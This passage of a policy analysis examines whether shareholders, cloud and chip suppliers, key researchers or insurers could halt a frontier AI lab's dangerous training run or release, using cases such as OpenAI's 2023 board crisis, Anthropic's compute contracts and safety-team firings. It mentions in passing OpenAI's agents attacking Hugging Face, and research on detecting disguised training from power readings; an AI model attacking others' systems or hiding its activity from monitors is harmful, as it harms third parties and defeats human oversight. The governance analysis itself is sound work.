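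The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke its promises and whether a donor can hold a lab to its mission. It also shows how easily a critic can miss the deadline to sue when a company changes gradually, since no single step may seem worth a lawsuit. Even if Musk had won, the case would not have helped against most founder-controlled labs, because they were funded by investors and have no charitable donors who could bring such a claim.

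### Could a judge act in time?

The Court of Chancery can order a temporary halt within days. The shareholder would have to show a reasonable chance of winning, a threat of harm that money could not repair, and that letting the lab proceed would do more harm than stopping it. Because the suit belongs to the company, the harm must be to the lab itself, such as criminal charges or lost customer trust. A judge who doubted the danger might hesitate to delay a product worth billions.

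Past cases have moved far more slowly. The second Boeing suit ended at the complaint stage, more than two and a half years after the accident. A July 2025 trial over privacy at Meta may have been the first oversight trial involving directors of a public company. It began 29 years after *Caremark*, and the parties settled on the second day.

Musk asked for an early injunction against OpenAI's conversion, but the judge refused in March 2025 and offered a faster trial instead. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, six months before the trial began. A lab could finish several training runs in that time.

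Fear of being sued can still influence a founder's decisions. But insurance often covers the cost of a suit, and a payment after a disaster repairs little of the harm. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for frontier AI, and in some ways perverse, because society relies on developers to find the dangers, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check models beforehand.

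A shareholder would have the best chance with a narrow request and a clear breach of the law. For example, an employee who owns shares might have documents showing that the lab will publish a model's parameters in ten days, that its framework requires a biological weapons test first, and that the founder has ordered staff to skip it. A judge could order the lab to delay the release until it had done the test, without having to decide how dangerous the model is. But the order might last only until the founder lawfully removed the test from the framework.

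## Could a cloud or chip supplier halt a training run?

A cloud provider could halt a lab's training run within minutes and without going to court, because it controls the computers. The lab's board could not overrule it. But cloud providers promise not to look at their customers' data, earn billions of dollars from the labs, and in several cases own part of them.

### What a lab rents and what it buys

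Labs train large models on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in one place. A lab can rent these chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, lease a whole data centre, or buy the chips and run them itself.

| What the lab gets | What the supplier could do | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity in a provider's data centre | Suspend the account or end the contract | Stops it |
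| A whole data centre leased from its owner | End the lease, usually after a notice period | Stops it, if the notice period ends before the run does |
| Chips the lab has bought | Withhold repairs, software updates and technical help | Slows it at most |
| Chips or capacity on order | Refuse or delay delivery | None, but it may prevent the next run |

Labs save copies of a model during training, so a lab that loses access could resume from the latest copy on another company's machines. But those copies may be on the first provider's storage. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, normally gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their files under its standard customer agreement. AWS does not promise this when it ends the agreement because of the customer's breach, so a careful lab would keep copies elsewhere.

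Suppliers have much less power over an open-weight release. Publishing a finished model takes one upload, and the lab can use a different host.

### What the standard terms allow

AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity poses a security risk to anyone, could expose AWS to liability, or seriously breaches the agreement. It can also end the agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice. A lab that AWS wrongly cut off could recover little of what it lost, because the agreement excludes lost profits and caps most damages at what the lab paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months.

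Google Cloud has similar powers. It may suspend a project without warning if a violation creates an emergency security issue, and it answers most appeals within two business days.

Both companies also publish lists of forbidden uses. AWS bans using its services to "threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". The October 2025 version of Google's policy covers illegal activity and "violence that can cause death, serious harm or injury". Google's examples of abuse are mostly ordinary computer crime, such as stolen passwords, malware and phishing. AWS has a separate policy on responsible AI, but it covers customers who use Amazon's own AI tools and deals with misuses such as disinformation.

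None of these rules clearly covers training a dangerous model. A lab that trains a model capable of designing a pathogen is not encouraging violence, and it may not be breaking any law. The rules more clearly cover an attack by the model, because AWS forbids violating the security of other people's networks. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from a rented AWS account, AWS could have suspended the account, but only after the attack had begun.

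AWS could better justify acting early under its power to suspend customers who pose a security risk to others. It needs only a reasonable belief in the risk, not proof of a breach. If an engineer gave AWS convincing test results, those might therefore be sufficient grounds for suspension.

### What the largest labs have signed

Labs that spend billions on computing negotiate their own contracts, which probably give them more protection than the standard terms. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus describes some of these. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, lists the minimum amounts that the company must spend:

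- $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033
- about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033
- $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036

Anthropic owes these sums even if it uses less computing than it planned. It can end one of the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A supplier that cut Anthropic off without a contractual right might therefore release it from tens of billions of dollars in future payments. The reported terms do not give the supplier a right to stop work it considers dangerous.

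CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, described similar "take-or-pay" contracts in its 2025 prospectus. Its customers commit to pay for several years of capacity whether or not they use it.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the closest known thing to a supplier's safety veto. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' press release did not mention this right. In posts collected by the software developer Simon Willison, Musk also said he had spent a lot of time with Anthropic's senior staff the week before, asking how they made sure their model was good for humanity.

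SpaceX may not need a safety clause to withdraw computing capacity from Anthropic, because either company can cancel their two agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX could take back the first block of capacity by early April 2027. But the notice period would give Anthropic time to finish a three-month training run.

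Musk might also cancel for reasons unrelated to safety. He said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

### Can a supplier tell that a run is dangerous?

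Cloud providers know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. They know much less about what the customer runs on them. AWS, for example, promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or obey the law.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) set out what providers could learn without breaking such promises. They judged that a provider could probably recognise a large training run and estimate how much computing it used. Without seeing the customer's code or data, the provider could not check what data the lab was training on or whether the lab had run a particular safety test. It could easily cut off a whole account, but could not yet single out one dangerous model.

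Researchers have since become much better at recognising training from physical signals. In each training step, the model produces an output, and then a second pass, which takes about twice as much computation, calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. This cycle affects the chips' power use in a way that is hard to hide.

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest unfamiliar cases, including disguised training, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.
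- *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy from five-second recordings made with an electrical probe, on models that the software had not seen before.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole data centre. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs.

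These methods could help a regulator find a secret training run. They are less useful to a company that rents 100,000 chips to a well-known lab, because it already knows the lab will train models on them. The company needs to know what the model can do, and power readings do not show that, because a model that can design a bioweapon might use as much electricity as one that can't.

A supplier that also invests in a lab may learn more about its research. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia saw some of the lab's secret research before investing. Nvidia was presumably checking whether the research was promising, but it could also have asked whether it was safe.

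### When suppliers have cut customers off

Cloud providers have suspended customers over harm to other people, although none of the cases below involved a training run.

On January 9, 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account the next day. AWS had found dozens of posts on Parler that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing partly that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. On January 21, a federal judge in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the contract allowed AWS to act immediately, and that Parler had not denied breaking the rules. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host in mid-February.

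The second case involved a much more powerful customer, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and disabled some of the unit's services on September 25, 50 days after the report. The company said its review relied on its own business records rather than the customer's content. But according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to AWS.

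AWS also shut down accounts linked to the spyware company NSO Group in July 2021. Later that year, an Islamic State propaganda site went offline after The Washington Post found it on AWS's servers, according to ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content*.

The Parler ruling suggests that a lab would struggle to get a quick court order against a provider that followed its contract. The Microsoft and Islamic State cases are less encouraging. Journalists uncovered the problem in both, which they could do because the harm was already happening. A dangerous training run might produce no visible harm until it was too late, and few people outside the lab would know about it.

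### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider and largest investor, and the two companies had an arrangement that could have let Microsoft stop a release. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, where Microsoft's representatives would see a model's risks and have a formal say.

Microsoft itself reportedly broke the approval rule in late 2022 by testing an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported this claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

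The tests caused no known disaster. But Microsoft wanted its search engine to overtake Google's, and in this case it was in more of a hurry than the lab it was supposed to help check. A joint board is a weak safeguard if both companies want to launch quickly and nobody else can enforce its rules.

### Would a supplier refuse a lab it partly owns?

Nvidia sells chips to many AI labs and has bought stakes in some of them. Bloomberg valued Nvidia's July 2026 deal with Safe Superintelligence at billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE. The lab said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, Dina reports. Nvidia would also reportedly provide half of the money in Thinking Machines' funding round.

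These labs would find it hard to defy Nvidia, which has both the chips and the money they need to grow. But Nvidia has little reason to use that leverage, because if it withheld chips from a lab, it would lose sales and reduce the value of its own shares in that lab.

Google and Amazon have a similar conflict of interest at Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may provide another $15 billion, in instalments that become available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to expand quickly, and a pause that delayed a milestone could also delay an instalment.

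The payment commitments also make a pause expensive for the lab. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $475 billion or more of cloud computing. SpaceX's capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month at the full rate, so leaving it idle for three months would waste more than $9 billion. Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers if it had enough demand. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that commitments this large leave investors betting on speed and unwilling to let labs slow down.

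However, under these contracts a supplier would not lose much if the lab itself decided to pause. Google would still receive its minimum payments, so it could encourage Anthropic to delay a risky run at little immediate cost. It would lose far more if it cut Anthropic off and the contract ended.

When computing is scarce, a supplier loses less money by refusing a customer because it can sell the capacity to others. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity it used "would easily be redeployed to other customers". That is a strong claim, because Anthropic reportedly provided more than a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it is true, SpaceX could afford to refuse Anthropic. But SpaceX also had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because it was explaining why it did not have to publish the contracts.

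Suppliers might also refuse to serve a lab to protect the rest of their business. Nvidia would probably lose much more if a disaster led governments to restrict AI everywhere than if it lost one customer. This motive should be strongest for a supplier with many customers and a small stake in the lab. But the past cases suggest that a supplier would wait for public harm or a government order before acting.

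### Ways round a refusal

A lab that loses one provider can look for another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer can also spread its work across several providers or countries. This is harder for a frontier training run than for a social network, because the chips usually have to be in one place. A lab may also need to rewrite its software if the new provider uses a different type of chip.

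The lab's biggest problem might be finding enough chips. Anthropic has contracts with at least six computing suppliers, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic could lose SpaceX's capacity before replacements arrive. Anthropic has arranged a further $213.8 billion of computing that depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or that can be terminated. It expects only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. A supplier that refuses a lab during a shortage could therefore delay its largest runs by months, even if it can't stop them permanently.

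Labs can avoid depending on cloud providers by owning their data centres. SpaceX trains xAI's Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, which it runs itself, according to the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). No cloud provider can cut off Musk's access there. Nvidia could refuse to sell him more chips, but it said in August 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switch", so it can't turn off the ones he already has. Musk has the strongest control over his lab of any founder, and he is also the least exposed to pressure from cloud and chip suppliers.

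Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are probably more vulnerable, since both rely on Nvidia to expand. But Nvidia's leverage also weakens with each delivery if the labs own the chips. If they rent them instead, whoever runs the data centre can still switch them off.

### Should private companies have this power?

Many people would object to Amazon or Nvidia deciding which AI research may continue. Nobody elected them, and they could use safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor or punish a customer they disliked. This problem is especially serious when the supplier has its own AI lab, as Google and SpaceX do. A wrongly suspended lab might lose months of work and recover only part of the cost.

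One reply is that suppliers already have this power. AWS can end a standard contract without giving a reason, so a published safety rule would make its decisions more predictable. The customer could also challenge a suspension in court by arguing that the supplier had broken the rule.

A supplier would do better to leave the judgement about danger to someone else. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold computing for a very large run until the developer proved it had notified the government or obtained any required approval. A private contract could similarly require a report from a named outside evaluator before the lab could use more than a certain number of chips. The supplier would only have to check whether the report had arrived and whether the evaluator had approved the run, without inspecting the lab's data or assessing the model itself.

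Such a condition would reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions and solve much of the supplier's information problem. It would not make the supplier want to enforce the rule, and it would have little effect on a lab that owned its chips. The best time to ask for it is before signing a large contract during a shortage, when the founder needs the computing power and the supplier could easily sell it to someone else.

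## What can key researchers achieve by threatening to leave?

A founder who owns a data centre still needs people who can train a model in it. Training runs on tens of thousands of chips often break down, and engineers learn to keep them going mostly by doing it. Few people have that experience, and rival labs compete hard to hire them. According to Contrary Research, Meta approached more than a dozen researchers at Thinking Machines in August 2025 and reportedly offered one of them, Andrew Tulloch, $1.5 billion over several years. Meta disputed the figure.

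A researcher in California can start work for a direct competitor the day after leaving, because the state's courts refuse to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, which bar former employees from working for rivals. The main exception covers people who sell their share of a business. Departing researchers may not take trade secrets, but they can still use their skills. English courts have traditionally been willing to enforce reasonable non-competes, so researchers at Ineffable Intelligence in London may be less free to move.

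### What staff can do

Researchers have no formal veto over a training run or a release. They have leverage, which they can use in several ways.

| Action | How it could stop a decision | How a founder could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Collective threat to leave | Nobody would remain to finish the run or serve customers | Give way, or bet that most people are bluffing |
| Single resignation | The lab loses a rare skill, and outsiders may take notice | Hire a replacement |
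| Refusing particular work | The run lacks people it needs, and they keep their jobs and their access to information | Give the work to others, or dismiss those who refuse |
| Public protest | Customers, recruits or governments may put pressure on the lab | Wait, or concede something cheap |

The law offers key researchers limited help. American labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a protest about danger to the public, and it does not protect managers.

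### OpenAI, November 2023

The best example of a collective threat is the revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors fired him as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, so neither investors nor staff could vote them out. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. He quit the company that day, and three senior researchers quit that night.

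Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. It refused, and on Sunday night it replaced Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and Greg Brockman and resigned. Microsoft had promised every employee a job. About 700 of the 770 employees signed, according to Fried and Reiter. Murati signed, and so did Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier. The board gave way on Tuesday night, four days after the dismissal. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

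The employees also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. They could have lost a lot of money by staying at a badly damaged company, but little by leaving, because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Each new signature also made staying less attractive.

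Some people may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, refused. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and its main stated reason was that he had leaked information. Mowshowitz's summary of Aschenbrenner's side in *OpenAI #8* mentions his refusal to sign and a memo he had written about what he saw at the company.

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but the workforce's threat to leave defeated them and restored him as chief executive. If the independent review was right that the firing was not about safety, the employees were not overruling a judgement that a model was dangerous. But they would have had the same leverage to overrule one. Staff this loyal give a founder a defence against directors in addition to any supervoting shares.

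### The departures from Thinking Machines

Murati faced a staff revolt herself in January 2026. She fired Barret Zoph, two of his colleagues quit, and two more people left the next day. Four of the five went to OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. The Information reported that Murati told staff she had fired him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said her company had been talking to Zoph and the two colleagues for weeks. She said Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and Murati fired him on Wednesday.

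In April, The Next Web counted three founding members of Thinking Machines whom OpenAI had hired, and The American Bazaar later counted five. One of the five, Lilian Weng, returned to OpenAI in July after months of severe illness (Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*), so not every departure was a protest. Стаценко reported that about a third of the team had left by November.

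The departures probably hurt the company's fundraising. The January exits "rattled" some investors, and the valuation under discussion fell from $50 billion in late 2025 to about $40 billion by September 2026. But that is still far above the July 2025 valuation. Murati found replacements, and made Soumith Chintala, who co-created the widely used AI software PyTorch at Meta, chief technology officer in Zoph's place.

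Nothing public suggests that the departures changed any of her decisions about training or releasing models. She kept the final say on technical matters, which colleagues had wanted Zoph to have, and the company released its Inkling model in July. If Simo's account is right, talking about leaving got Zoph dismissed within two days. The dispute was about authority rather than safety, but it suggests that a founder who can tolerate delay and a lower valuation can survive losing much of the founding team.

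### Project Maven

Employees had more success with a public protest at Google, where the founders also controlled the votes. In 2017 the company began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. The number of signatories later reached about 4,000, roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned.

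On June 1, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about 51% of the votes at Google's parent company at the time, so staff can influence decisions even at a company its founders control.

But the concession was small. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million to a company with annual revenue above $100 billion, although managers had hoped it would lead to larger deals. Google finished the work it had promised, and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

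### Resignations and dismissals over AI safety

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the superalignment team's research on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team. Later that month, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee under Altman to make recommendations, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model.

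Others left too, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned earlier that year. He told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on AI's risks faced a "chilling effect" inside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its safety record and pointed to the new committee and an anonymous hotline for staff (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The departures are not known to have stopped any training run. They may have had a slower effect, since the committee was later removed from Altman's control and given the power to halt releases.

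Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, was a researcher in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving the industry because Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

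Coxon told *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that competition would push it to skip steps (Mills, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, but did not resign (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

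Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down. He promised outside evaluators permanent access like employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. Coxon may have contributed to this, but both companies were already under pressure because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither promise stopped a run, and evaluators with access can warn but cannot forbid anything.

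The dispute at OpenAI a few weeks later was about dismissals rather than resignations. Around the start of October, the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each dispute the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said she was told it was for opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked for it to be removed, but the IT staff never removed it. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations,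 and denied sharing the company's intellectual property (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI says all three researchers repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published details, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

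The three researchers published a joint letter on October 8 urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations but did not announce that it would reinstate the researchers, who said colleagues were already afraid to speak up. Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is accurate, employees who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid outside evaluators altogether.

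### Why threats over safety are weaker

About 91% of OpenAI's staff backed the 2023 revolt, a far larger share than any protest over AI safety has drawn. The largest such protest is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the day after its release. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

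The signatories did not threaten to leave either. They asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development in case the world needs them. Amodei also signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

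Equity gives employees a reason to stay quiet. Labs usually pay staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees earn them by staying for a set time. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. At Thinking Machines, staff have to stay a year before any shares vest. Employees can leave and keep the shares that have vested, but a pause that lowered the company's value would still cost them and all their colleagues money. Employees' shares were a reason to join the 2023 revolt, but they would be a reason to stay out of a revolt over safety.

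OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and tied the agreements to the employees' shares. In 2024 it said it would release former staff from them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited OpenAI for this but warned that staff might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws reduce some of that risk.

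Researchers also tend to be loyal to the founder. About 20 of the first 30 or so researchers at Thinking Machines had come from OpenAI, many presumably to work with Murati. People who distrust a founder are less likely to join, and those who lose faith later often leave one at a time, which gives the founder time to replace them.

AI may make researchers easier to replace. Nolan reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models were already writing most of the code merged into its codebase. If AI systems take over more of the training work, a founder will need fewer people. For a while, though, this could increase the leverage of the few who still understand the whole system, because nobody else could check what the AI systems were doing.

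Cautious researchers also have to consider that if they leave, the lab loses the people most likely to object next time. If they join a rival, they may help a less careful company catch up. Coxon avoided this by leaving the industry, but he can no longer see what Anthropic is training.

The same worry about rivals discourages researchers from acting together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that no lab can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals. A researcher who believes this may see little point in stopping one training run.

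### A few people who cannot be replaced

A revolt can succeed without most of the staff if the right people take part. Suppose a training run relies on 40 specialists and could continue without ten of them, but no more. Eleven could stop it by refusing to work, even at a lab with 5,000 employees. They would meet two of the conditions for a veto point better than almost any investor or judge, because they could see the warning signs first and act the same day.

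In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed the feature, Bloomberg reported. The engineers caused the delay without resigning.

Refusing to work on a run has advantages over quitting. The researchers keep their salaries and unvested shares while the founder employs them, and they can return to the run once somebody has tested the model. If the founder fired all of them, the run would still stop, at least until replacements learned to resume it from a saved copy. That might take weeks, which could be long enough for a proper safety test.

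Researchers who threaten to leave as a group have to agree on what they have seen, and the founder may try to win over a few of them with money or promises. They could prepare by deciding in advance which test result would make them stop, and by pledging to act only if enough of the others did, so that nobody would have to refuse alone. There is no public example of researchers halting a frontier run this way, but such a standoff might never become public, so this is weak evidence that it can't work.

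Researchers have much less leverage over an open-weight release, because the model is already finished and a founder with access to the parameters could publish them without anyone's help.

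## Can insurers make a lab stop?

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent the losses it covers, and it could refuse to cover an AI lab unless the lab halted a dangerous training run. That refusal would be a veto only if someone else required the lab to have insurance, as American law does for nuclear reactors. Otherwise, the founder can usually go without insurance, and a lab with billions in the bank can afford to.

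### How an insurer can influence a customer

Insurers can charge careless customers more or exclude particular causes of loss from a policy. They can attach conditions, such as a yearly audit, and send inspectors who recommend changes. They can also decline to renew a policy when it ends, usually after a year.

The conditions in an insurance policy don't forbid the customer to do anything. Suppose an insurer covers a lab on condition that an outside evaluator tests each model before release. If the founder skips the test, the insurer can refuse to pay for any harm that follows, but the founder can still release the model. The insurer may not learn about the skipped test until it receives a claim. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had wrongly stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor logins. Travelers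 discovered this only after hackers had attacked the company.

A law, a lender or a customer can make insurance compulsory. Banks that finance data centres normally require the owner to insure the building, and large companies often require their suppliers to have liability insurance. A lab that lost its insurance might lose the loan or the customer. But a policy on a data centre pays for fire and flood damage, so the insurer has little reason to ask what the models inside can do.

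California employers must insure their staff against workplace injuries, and the state can order an employer without this coverage to stop its employees from working. Such an order would halt most training runs. But the insurer is concerned with injuries to staff, not harm to the public, and a lab refused by every private insurer could buy a policy from a fund the state set up.

### What cover the labs can get

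Ordinary liability policies often cover harm from AI because nothing in them excludes it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many are now trying to remove it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording most insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers every frontier language model because it includes any machine-learning model "trained on data with the ability to create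 content or responses".

Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to developing AI as well as using it, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A founder whose policy has this exclusion would probably have to use their own money or the lab's to pay the costs of a shareholder suit over a dangerous model.

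It is unclear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were using them. George Lewin-Smith, who co-founded the specialist AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but he sells the cover that their customers would then need.

Developers can still buy some insurance, though far less than they might need. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance news site, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that build models.

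Anthropic's 2026 prospectus warns investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that some of the compensation the company has promised to others has no upper limit, and that its directors' insurance is becoming more expensive. The company's policies also did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

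Both labs have considered using investors' money to fill the gap. OpenAI discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put OpenAI's available investor funds at about $60 billion. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, which is over 400 times the cover reported for OpenAI. But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than $131 billion on computing.

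Several startups sell specialist AI policies. One, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes a safety standard for AI agents and ties its insurance to audits against it. This could reward careful businesses, but most of the new policies are for companies that use AI rather than those that train frontier models. Testudo, for example, does not yet insure AI developers, and it promises customers no invasive audits.

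### Who would pay for a catastrophe

California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The table shows who would pay for a $1 billion loss and two larger losses if the lab had $300 million of insurance and $2 billion in cash, and a court held it liable for the full amount.

| Total loss | Insurers pay | The lab pays | Victims and governments bear |
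|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $2 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.3 billion | $2 billion | $97.7 billion |

Real victims could easily do worse. An exclusion might apply, earlier copyright claims might have used up the cover, or nobody might be able to prove that the lab's model caused the harm.

The insurers lose the same $300 million in every row, so they have no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster. The total expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurers' share is only $3 million. A safety measure that halved the chance would save them $1.5 million a year, so they could offer only a small discount for it.

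Insurers would charge more than $3 million, to allow for uncertainty and profit, but even several times that sum would hardly influence a large lab. Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing at the full rate, so $3 million buys about 42 minutes.

### Do insurers act as regulators?

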